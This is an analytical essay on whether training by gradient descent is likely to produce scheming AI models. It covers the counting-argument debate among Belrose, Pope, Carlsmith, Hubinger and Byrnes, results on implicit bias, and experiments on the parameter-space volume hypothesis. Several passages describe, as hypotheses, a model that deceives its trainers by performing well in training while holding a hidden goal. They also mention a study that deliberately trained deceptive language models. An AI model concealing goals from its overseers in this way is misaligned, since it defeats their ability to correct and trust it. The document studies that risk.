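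Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does nothing like picking at random among the functions that fit, and that the argument for scheming fails for the same reason. The parody refutes the strict argument, which requires SGD to treat every counted possibility alike, but its force against the hazy argument is less clear. Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about which solutions SGD favors would have been right to give overfitting a substantial probability too. Learning that SGD avoids overfitting also need not tell us which goals it favors. Suppose Bob went golfing last weekend in a city that has ten cinemas for every golf course and mostly Chinese restaurants. We have learned something about his taste in leisure, but a Chinese restaurant is still a reasonable guess for where he will have dinner.

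Inferring a low probability of scheming from the failure of the overfitting prediction requires a property that SGD favours and that generalizing networks have but schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but whether schemers lack it was already in dispute. Behaving the same way during and after training is not clearly such a property either, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

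### Minds drawn at random

*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, likens these arguments to a style of creationist reasoning. The creationist calculates the chance that a functioning protein would assemble itself by luck, gets roughly one in 10^77, and concludes that it needed a designer. The calculation leaves out selection, which preserves small improvements. It also ignores the resemblance between working proteins. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so a lineage that has one needs relatively few changes to evolve the other.

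Gyges finds the same omissions in Yudkowsky's case for near-certain catastrophe. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers to consider all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, and later material on the same theme warns of a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences. But developers start from existing systems and train them on data that people produced, rather than drawing minds at random.

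This works against anyone who argues from the size of the space of minds. It works less well against Carlsmith, who accepts that training selects for models with high reward and counts only those. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly says that an AI could pursue something its developers never trained it to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". Selection explains why proteins function, since organisms with broken ones tended to die. It explains much less about features that didn't affect survival or reproduction, and a goal that makes no difference to reward may be like one of those features.

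Gyges does not call AI inherently safe, and accepts that incautious developers could bring about a disaster.

### Equal probability for what?

The step from "more" to "more likely" relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. Belrose and Pope reject it altogether. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice to behave that way. If a die were equally likely to come to rest in any orientation, it would regularly balance on its corners. The principle would also give any event a 50% chance if we divided the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

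An essay from May 2026 makes the same complaint using Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if we pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. Each method treats all its options as equally likely, but the options are different in each case.

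A commenter objected that friendly goals will occupy a tiny share of nearly any space one chooses, unless one deliberately builds them in. The essay's author replied that this was itself a counting argument, made across the possible choices of space. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author noted, hardly any would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces animals with legs. Nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces an AI that leaves us alive. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the more the count differs from how developers train real systems.

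A very small network shows how the answer depends on what one counts. The network is a single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b > 0, and 0 otherwise. Each of the parameters w1, w2 and b is either +1 or −1, so there are eight possible settings.

| w1 | w2 | b | Output at (0,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
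| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit can compute six of the 16 possible functions from the four inputs to 0 or 1. Five of them come from one setting each, and the sixth, which always outputs 0, comes from three.

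Suppose the training data consist of one example, in which the correct output for (0,0) is 0. The four settings with b = −1 fit it. Three of them output 0 at (1,1), so counting settings gives a probability of 3/4 that the trained unit will output 0 there. But the four settings compute only two different functions, and only one of those outputs 0 at (1,1), so counting functions gives 1/2. Including the functions that the unit cannot compute also gives 1/2, because eight of the 16 functions fit the example and four of those output 0 at (1,1).

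Counting settings assumes that all settings are equally likely. Suppose instead that w1 and w2 each have a 90% chance of being +1. Then the setting with both at +1 has 81% of the remaining probability, and the best guess at (1,1) is 1. Parameter-space volume always depends on a distribution in this way. Even with a distribution chosen, SGD may not find solutions in proportion to their volume, and researchers have tried to measure whether it does.

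### Counting with weights

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions in their parody. He asked readers to find the mistake in a simpler argument: if some data points lie on a straight line, a learner should memorize them, because there is only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger said the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to learn the line. Many programs compute the same line, including short ones padded with bits that do nothing.

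Suppose a network's memory holds eight million bits. If a table of the training answers takes up four million of them, the other four million can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 states of the memory contain that table. If a program that actually adds takes 8,000 bits, it leaves 7,992,000 free and appears in 2^7,992,000 states, which is 2^3,992,000 times as many. In general, something that takes *n* bits to specify appears in about 2^(−*n*) of the possible states. Counting this way favours generalization, so the parody's absurd conclusion no longer follows.

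In the exchange that followed, the essay's side objected that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that the theory can be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size, and that his real objection was that the parody's count matched no sensible model of learning. A critic pointed out that Hubinger had said in a talk that there is essentially one model with exactly the intended goals. That cannot be a count of parameter settings, since many settings compute any given function. Hubinger attributed this to the informality of the talk and conceded that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely.

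The eight-setting unit partly supports both sides. Counting settings does favour the simplest function, as Hubinger's reasoning suggests. But "always 0" gets three settings because of how this particular unit adds its inputs and compares the total with zero, which can be worked out without writing a program. Under a different distribution, "always 0" was no longer ahead of the other functions.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are one argument. In the counting version, the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter text than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the text stops there, whatever random bits come next in memory become the goal. If naming helpfulness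 takes 100 bits, leaving the goal open allows 2^100 times as many settings, the same ratio that Carlsmith invented. So a learner could favour short descriptions, generalize perfectly well on addition and still acquire a goal that nobody intended. If it picked the single simplest goal instead, that would be something like "blackness", which is no better for us.

A reviewer who had rated the essay +9 for its parody lowered the rating to +1 because of Byrnes's comment, but still doubted that counting possibilities is informative when they have different weights. We can count lottery tickets because each has the same chance of winning. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. Another participant replied that under every reasonable weighting he could think of,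 the unwanted generalizations far outweigh the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why this argument didn't also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction data. Neither derived a weighting from a real network, which would be needed to settle the disagreement.

### Assuming a capable planner

A model can have an unspecified goal without lowering its training score only if it plans well. A delivery robot whose goal is blackness and that can't plan will wander towards dark corners and earn no reward, so training will soon change it. A capable planner with the same goal will deliver parcels for as long as that helps it get more blackness later. Byrnes says that for such a system, every goal is compatible with the training data. This is the main difference between goals and addition, since a network that has learned addition wrongly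 will make mistakes in its sums, but a schemer can do its training tasks correctly despite having the wrong goal.

Belrose and Pope's defenders can answer that deceptive planning is complicated, so any count that favours simplicity should count against it. Byrnes agrees. Randomly initialized networks cannot plan deceptively, and neither could GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. But people who worry about schemers are asking what a powerful AI would want. They take its ability to plan as given, so it doesn't matter how improbable that ability was. Byrnes also accepts that if we have other reasons to think a system won't scheme, counting arguments are negligible evidence of catastrophe. He thinks scheming is far beyond small game-playing agents like those of Langosco and colleagues, and is unsure whether the idea of scheming is a good way to think about current language models.

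The assumption skips over the order in which things happen in training. A network doesn't first become a capable planner and then receive a goal. Its motives and its abilities grow together, and Carlsmith notes that until a model understands its situation, training penalizes schemer-like goals whenever they cost it reward. By the time the model could scheme, it might already want something that training has shaped. (Byrnes's picture also needs a separate place in the network for a goal to occupy, and Belrose and Pope deny that there will be one.)

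Byrnes traces some of the disagreement to a difference between short programs and fast ones. Solomonoff induction, an idealized theory of prediction that considers every possible program, gives shorter programs more weight, however long they take to run. A speed prior gives less weight to programs that need more computation. The two can weight the same program very differently. For example, a program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation is short, but it would not finish its first move in any reasonable time.

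Scheming seems more likely if training favours short programs, because a program can state a goal briefly and leave the planner to work out everything else, including the deception. It seems less likely if training favours fast programs, because a schemer has to track both the truth and the story it is telling. Byrnes thinks the evidence from speed is real but might be infinitesimal, whereas Carlsmith expects the extra reasoning to matter more than the simplicity of the goal. Standard networks do a fixed amount of computation for each output, which seems to support Carlsmith's view. One participant argued that this matters less as networks grow, because larger ones have room for algorithms that need more computation.

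Hubinger cited an experiment in which his own team deliberately trained language models to deceive and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning survived in large models but not in small ones. A critic replied that the researchers had put the deception there themselves, so its survival is weak evidence about deception that a model arrives at as a means to some other goal.

### The 0.1% forecast

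Belrose and Pope conclude with an estimate of "perhaps 0.1% or less" for the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems. Refuting an argument for a claim does not make the claim improbable, so this estimate needs separate support. They offer three brief reasons based on the inductive biases of neural networks.

They say that modern deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, in which it would be hard to implement the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. But a language model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain over many outputs, so shallow circuits do not limit its planning. Shallow circuits may push the planning into text that people can read, which Carlsmith suggests developers encourage.

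They also point out that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. This is the most specific of their reasons, and researchers can test the underlying bias. But it is not obvious how to apply this argument to language models, since a model that answers questions well must already respond very differently to two sentences that differ by the word "not".

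Finally, they see no plausible account of inductive bias on which networks would favour scheming. They think the idea grew out of speculation about Solomonoff induction, which no physical computer can carry out. They consider parts of the brain a better comparison, and the language areas of the cortex do not pretend to process language in pursuit of a hidden objective. One respondent replied that worries about scheming are much older than that speculation, and that intuitions about the space of all programs sometimes contributed to them but were never very important. The cortex is also an odd basis for the argument, because the worry is about whole agents, and whole people often deceive others to get ahead.

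A respondent who shared their low opinion of counting arguments still thought 0.1% was far too confident, given how little anyone knows about how future systems will work. He found it more plausible that developers would reward scheming by accident. Carlsmith added that the essay had left out arguments about the path that training takes. In one, a model picks up an ambitious goal early on, as a by-product of learning its tasks, and begins to scheme once it understands its situation. This argument doesn't depend on SGD choosing evenly among all possible goals.

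Belrose and Pope's 0.1% and Carlsmith's 25% differ partly because they are answers to different questions. Carlsmith's figure is for a capable model that pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Belrose and Pope's is for future AI systems in general, and they doubt that the kind of goal the argument needs will exist. Someone who thought models like Carlsmith's would be very rare could accept both figures, although none of the three writers does.

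Belrose and Pope promised to discuss inductive biases in more detail in a later post. None of the posts that link to their essay, up to May 2026, appears to be that post. Carlsmith had said he was looking forward to it. He thought direct evidence that SGD is biased against schemers would be much more interesting than the philosophical merits of counting. If such evidence existed, he would happily give counting arguments less attention.

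## Theorems about which solution gradient descent reaches

Mathematicians have found some of the direct evidence about SGD that Carlsmith asked for, but only for models far too simple to scheme. The simplest case has two weights and one training example.

Suppose a model predicts w1x1 + w2x2, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5. All weights on the line w1 + 2w2 = 5 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches (1, 2) if it starts from (0, 0), and (3.4, 0.8) if it starts from (3, 0). For the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4.

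The gradient of (w1 + 2w2 − 5)² is 2(w1 + 2w2 − 5) times (1, 2), so every update is a multiple of the training input. From (3, 0), the weights can only move along the direction (1, 2), and they reach the line of solutions at (3.4, 0.8). That direction is perpendicular to the line, so gradient descent always stops at the solution nearest to its start. Training also never changes the prediction for the input (2, −1), because that input is perpendicular to (1, 2). The model that started at (0, 0) predicts 0 for it before and after training, and the model that started at (3, 0) predicts 6.

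The same reasoning explains why the delivery robot's weights, which started at zero, ended at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. Each update to a linear model is a combination of training inputs, however many weights the model has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, proves this minimum-norm result. Where the training data don't constrain the model, the starting weights determine what it does. The optimizer also matters. Adam would move both weights equally, from (0, 0) to about (1.67, 1.67), and the model would then predict 1.67 for the input (1, 0).

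### How long the starting point matters

Most practical training includes something the example left out, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-weight model, weight decay would gradually remove any part of the weights that doesn't affect the output on the training example, so both runs would end close to (1, 2).

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether the starting weights still matter after training in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They varied the scale of these random weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, a nine-layer network classified more than 99.5% of its training images correctly at every scale, but its accuracy on new images was 85.0% with the smallest starting weights and 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through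 the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across the starting scales. With a standard recipe of faster SGD, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, it was 94.2% at every scale. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from pressures that accumulate during training rather than from the bias already present in a random network. But they measured accuracy on more photographs of the same kind, and two networks that agree on those can still differ on less familiar inputs, as the two delivery robots did.

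The experiments did not include language models. In them, the starting weights affected the final solution when training steps were small and nothing shrank the weights. Gentle fine-tuning can resemble these conditions, and it starts from a whole pretrained model.

Exact predictions are hard even for linear networks. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends earlier results from infinitely small steps to steps of finite size, in networks that multiply each input by its own chain of weights. Training still reaches the solution of a minimization problem that depends on the initialization, but the initialization in the formula must now be corrected. The correction depends on the step size and the whole path of training, so finding it exactly requires running the training first.

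### The largest margin

For classification, the solution gradient descent reaches can be independent of the starting weights. A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. If one set of weights classifies every training example correctly, many others do too, just as many straight lines can separate two clusters of dots. The margin is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest dot. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the line with the largest margin, although the loss has no term for the margin.

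The usual loss for classification keeps falling as the scores for the correct answers rise, but it never reaches zero. The weights therefore grow forever, their starting values become negligible, and only their direction affects how the model classifies. An example with score *u* contributes roughly e^(−u) to the gradient. An example with a score of 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, so the examples nearest the boundary between classes eventually determine the direction of the weights.

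The proof requires data that a linear classifier can separate, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. It covers only the limit as the number of steps, *t*, goes to infinity. For almost all data sets, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log *t*, so halving it can require going from a thousand steps to a million. Soudry and colleagues add that a different optimizer, such as Adam, has a different bias.

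In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to a class of deep networks in which scaling all the parameters scales the output in a fixed way. They also saw margins keep growing in small image classifiers, according to *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that researchers cared about margins because known bounds guarantee that a classifier with a large margin does well on new data. Those bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover a parcel on a bare floor. In the robot's case, the mat entered the calculation as 3 and the parcel as 1, so the largest-margin direction gives the mat three times the parcel's weight. The large margin helps the robot recognize more rooms like the training rooms, but it comes from relying mostly on the mat, which is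 the wrong object.

### Simple solutions first

Other theorems concern the order in which a network learns things. The best understood case is matrix factorization, in which a model learns a table of numbers as the product of two or more other tables. A table has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row, and higher ranks allow more independent patterns. When there are fewer measurements than entries, many tables fit the measurements. Gradient descent from small random weights tends to find one with low rank.

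This happens because the weights for each pattern grow exponentially near zero, at a rate set by how strongly that pattern links inputs to outputs in the data. Suppose two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and their weights start at 0.001. When the stronger pattern's weights reach 1, the weaker pattern's weights have reached only about 0.03. Since the output depends on products of two weights, the weaker pattern contributes only about 0.001, so the network has in effect learned the stronger pattern before starting on the weaker one. If both had started at 0.5, they would have grown almost together.

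Saxe and colleagues described this stagewise learning in deep linear networks in 2014. The loss stays nearly flat, drops quickly as the network learns a pattern, and then flattens again. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives one explanation of simplicity bias for several kinds of network, where a simple solution is one that needs few units. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the relevant units are attention heads, which move information between tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that the solutions of a narrow network reappear as resting points inside any wider one. They also prove that two units with identical weights stay identical under infinitely small gradient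 steps, so a wide network can go on behaving like a narrow one. Their full analysis of learning covers two-layer linear and quadratic networks, including a simplified form of attention, and they describe some of its steps as heuristic.

Two results from 2026 go further into nonlinear networks. Both are for networks that use the common ReLU unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

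- Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how deep networks first leave a very small initialization. Along the best escape route, the strongest pattern in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other. That is a factor of two in the sixteenth layer.
- Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, consider very wide two-layer networks under noisy SGD with weight decay. As the noise goes to zero, the units collapse onto a limited number of distinct directions, and the network computes a function made of flat pieces.

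The bias towards low-frequency, or smooth, functions that Belrose and Pope cited is another version of "simple first". Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts, though with enough training a network can fit both. In very wide networks whose parameters barely move, the error in each pattern decays exponentially at its own rate, usually faster for smooth patterns. If a smooth pattern has rate 1 and a jagged one has rate 0.01, then after 5 units of time less than 1% of the smooth error remains, compared with about 95% of the jagged error.

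### Would random guessing do as well?

In these results, gradient descent determines which solution is reached. The volume hypothesis holds instead that SGD's biases matter little, because among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) examined this hypothesis for matrix factorization in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* by comparing gradient descent with random sampling of weights, which they call "guess and check".

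In the two-weight model, suppose both weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and only pairs with w1 + 2w2 = 5 are kept. Their predictions for (1, 0) average 1, which matches gradient descent's prediction when it starts from (0, 0), but they vary with a standard deviation of about 0.9. For the perpendicular input (2, −1), the predictions have the same distribution as they would if the pairs didn't have to fit the data.

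Alexander and colleagues prove that something similar happens as a matrix factorization becomes wider. For linear networks and some nonlinear ones, the random table approaches a table of independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. Guess and check then generalizes no better than a single random draw made without the data. For two-layer linear networks with suitable measurements and a very small initialization, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent generalizes well at any width, with a probability that rises as the network widens. So in some cases good generalization does require gradient descent.

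Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is nearly rank one, so a deep network with randomly drawn weights is already close to the true table if that table is also rank one. The probability that a random guess which fits the data generalizes badly is at most a constant divided by the number of layers. The proof applies to linear networks with rescaled random weights, a rank-one target and suitable measurements.

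In the demonstrations, the learner had to recover a 5 × 5 table of rank one from 15 measurements. Guess and check did worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with one type of nonlinear unit. Large language models are both wide and deep, but the theorems increase only width or only depth, so they don't show which effect is stronger when both increase.

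### When simplicity helps and when it hurts

A preference for simple functions favours the true rule over memorization, but it can also favour a shortcut over the true rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate which will happen. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a predictor is

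(bits to describe the predictor) + *N* × (average bits to correct its predictions per example)

where *N* is the number of training examples. A crude predictor is cheap to describe but costs more on every example, so it wins when data are scarce and loses when they are plentiful.

They tested this by training a small network to sort images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. In one set-up, the digit's colour matched the answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. Encoding the answers takes about 0.81 bits per example with the colour rule and none with the shape rule. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), the network should switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. In the experiment, the networks did move from colour to shape as the data grew.

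More data could also make things worse. In another set-up, the labels contradicted the digit's shape 15% of the time, and a column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns. A network that memorized all the patterns could use them to interpret the colour and predict the label more accurately than it could from the shape. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data but switched to the patterns when they had a lot. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

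This is a real prediction, but "simple" has a particular meaning here. Marty and colleagues measure how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn a rule alone, and use that to estimate how much information it takes to describe the rule. Their theory uses how quickly each rule is learned separately to predict what happens when the rules compete, but it doesn't explain why one rule is quicker to learn. Anyone making the prediction also has to know the candidate rules in advance.

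In the delivery robot example, parcels and mats predict reward equally well in the training rooms, so the formula's per-example term is the same for both rules. The formula therefore selects the rule with the shorter description at every *N*, and adding more rooms of the same kind never changes the result.

In larger image models, simplicity bias also comes with both benefits and harms. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They measured simplicity bias by how much more the model responded to low-frequency changes in an image than to high-frequency ones. In one model, smoothing the units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias tended to do better on images unlike the fine-tuning data, but were less resistant to images altered to fool them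 directly.

The bias can also prevent a network from learning some patterns at all. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) warns that an attention model stuck too long on one plateau may finish training before it learns the more complex patterns. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites other 2026 work in which transformers were so strongly biased toward simple rules that researchers could construct noisy data sets the transformers failed to learn from.

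### Changing the optimizer

Muon is a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. An ordinary gradient update to a table of weights contains several patterns, some much stronger than others. Muon makes them all equally strong before applying the update, which speeds up training.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that the Muon optimizer removes the "simple first" ordering. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified Muon grows every pattern at the same rate from the start. It finishes learning a pattern of strength *s* after a time proportional to √*s*, so the weakest patterns finish first. Gradient descent instead learns each pattern after a plateau whose length is proportional to 1/*s*, so it learns the strongest first.

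One of their experiments resembles the example of the parcel and the mat. They trained a small image network on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each image, whose position also identified the digit. Then they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD relied mostly on the digit, while the one trained with Muon relied mostly on the pixel, though only the optimizer and its settings differed. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon relied on the digit more successfully, as one would expect if SGD favors the strongest cue.

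In another task, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected by one simple rule. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD found the rule and got the other 35 right, whereas simplified Muon fitted the 14 perfectly and failed on the rest.

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could count in steps of −2, which it had not been trained on, almost as well as in steps of 2, but the networks trained with Muon or Adam could not. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to the loss that language models use, added the normalization or the extra layers that ordinary transformers have, or made the attention heads smaller. Every run took minutes on a single graphics card. The experiments are good evidence that the optimizer affects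 which rule a network learns, but weak evidence that SGD would lead a language model to learn the better rule.

### The distance to systems with goals

These theorems apply to models that take an input and return an output, and whose training data are fixed in advance. They don't cover networks that plan, or the feedback in reinforcement learning, where an agent's behaviour partly determines its training data. For example, a robot that starts to favour mats will visit more mats, and its next update will depend on what it finds there.

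The theorems' measures of simplicity also do little to distinguish goals. In the toy robot, going to parcels and going to mats each take one weight, so counting patterns or units cannot separate them. The engineers can instead read off the strength of each cue. In a language model, the cues would be internal features, such as what the user asked for or what a grader is likely to check, and pretraining has already set their strengths. Someone would have to measure those strengths before the theorems could be useful.

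The two-weight model suggests that if a schemer and a sincere model behaved identically on all the training data, the difference between them would resemble the direction (2, −1), along which the updates never move the weights. Training would leave the weights' position along that direction at its initial value, unless weight decay shrank it. In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so updates made for other reasons could still shift the model toward or away from scheming.

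## Measurements of how much parameter space each solution fills

Researchers test how much SGD's own bias matters by drawing a small network's parameters at random until some draws fit the training data, then comparing these networks with networks of the same architecture trained by SGD. If the two groups behave alike on new inputs, the parameter-function map explains that behavior and SGD is only a fast way to find a network that fits. A difference between the groups would show that SGD adds a bias.

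The random draw has to be over parameters, because a function drawn at random from all those that fit the training data would predict unseen outputs no better than chance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. If the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, then 19^16 functions fit, and 19^15 of them give each possible value of f(0), so picking one at random predicts f(0) no better than guessing. If random networks generalize, it is because some functions come from many more parameter settings than others, as "always 0" did in the three-parameter unit.

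Sampling random networks until some fit the training data can take too much computation. With two classes, random labels match *n* training examples with probability 1/2^n, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks don't label at random, but their chance of fitting also falls quickly as examples are added. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this problem, but their results conflict.

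### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew attention to the parameter-function map in 2019. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the 2019 work showed that the probability of a random network computing a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex.

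That result concerned untrained networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether the bias survives training. For training data S and a function f that fits them, they compared two probabilities:

- P_B(f | S) is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f, given that it fits S.
- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, run until the network fits S, ends at f.

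The rules of probability give P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) for a function f that fits the training data S, where P(f) is the parameter-space volume of f and P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit. This is Bayesian inference with the volumes as the prior. If SGD found each function with probability P_B(f | S), it would be a Bayesian sampler.

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 further images, which allows 2^100 functions, or about 10^30. They ran SGD a million times and drew a million random samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes in both cases. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under random sampling.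 The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. They found similar agreement for pictures of clothing and for film reviews, and concluded that the parameter-function map, not SGD, is the main reason networks generalize.

Their explanation is that each function has a region of parameters that compute it and a region of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If the parameter regions vary in size over hundreds of orders of magnitude, functions with larger parameter regions will probably also have larger regions of starting points. If so, random sampling and the optimizer should agree less when the parameter regions are closer in size, and they did. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the functions that both methods found covered 99.3% of random sampling's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The error was 5.8% for random sampling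 and 13.4% for the optimizer.

They also point to a parallel in biology. Simulated evolution tends to reach each folded RNA shape roughly in proportion to how many genetic sequences produce it. If this holds more widely, much of the inductive bias of both evolution and SGD could come from a many-to-one map, regardless of how similar mutations are to gradient steps.

There are two reasons for caution. Drawing random networks until a million of them fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a formula that describes random networks of infinite width. They also claim only that volume explains why networks generalize at all. Smaller differences in generalization depended on the training settings. With Adam, for example, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Differences of this size could easily determine which of two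 rules a network learns when both do well on the test images.

### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled random networks instead of relying on a formula, a procedure they called "guess and check". The random networks that fit a few training examples did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. The paper proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this result.

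Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce very large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and SGD stops at a solution that only just fits. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly, against 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer in these networks changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network picks.

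They then ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. This further training improved accuracy on new images in almost every case, whereas it should have made little difference if volume were all that mattered. SGD therefore moves to better solutions even though they fill only a small part of the parameter space where networks fit the training data.

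Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, with at most 32 training images. Wider networks did better under SGD but no better under guess and check. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and the same or worse under SGD. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues proved that in matrix factorization, extra width harms guess and check and extra depth helps it. Depth may help there because their theorems concern a very simple target.

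### Wang–Landau sampling

Physicists, who use "entropy" for the logarithm of a volume, found evidence on the other side. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated volumes of parameter space for a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among parameter settings that fitted the training points, the most common test accuracy, measured by volume, was very high. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to several tasks and found that the typical network with a low training loss usually generalized at least as well as one trained with SGD.

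Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used so little. Testing this required far more than 32 examples, too many for guess and check, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. Physicists developed it to count how many arrangements of a system have each energy level. Here it estimates g(A, Q), the number of parameter settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

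Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so measuring volume is a matter of counting, as it was for the three-parameter unit. But the smallest of these networks has 75,958 weights, and the number of possible settings has 22,866 digits. An ordinary random walk through them would spend nearly all its time among networks that don't fit the data. The Wang–Landau algorithm keeps pushing the walk away from places it has already been:

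1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
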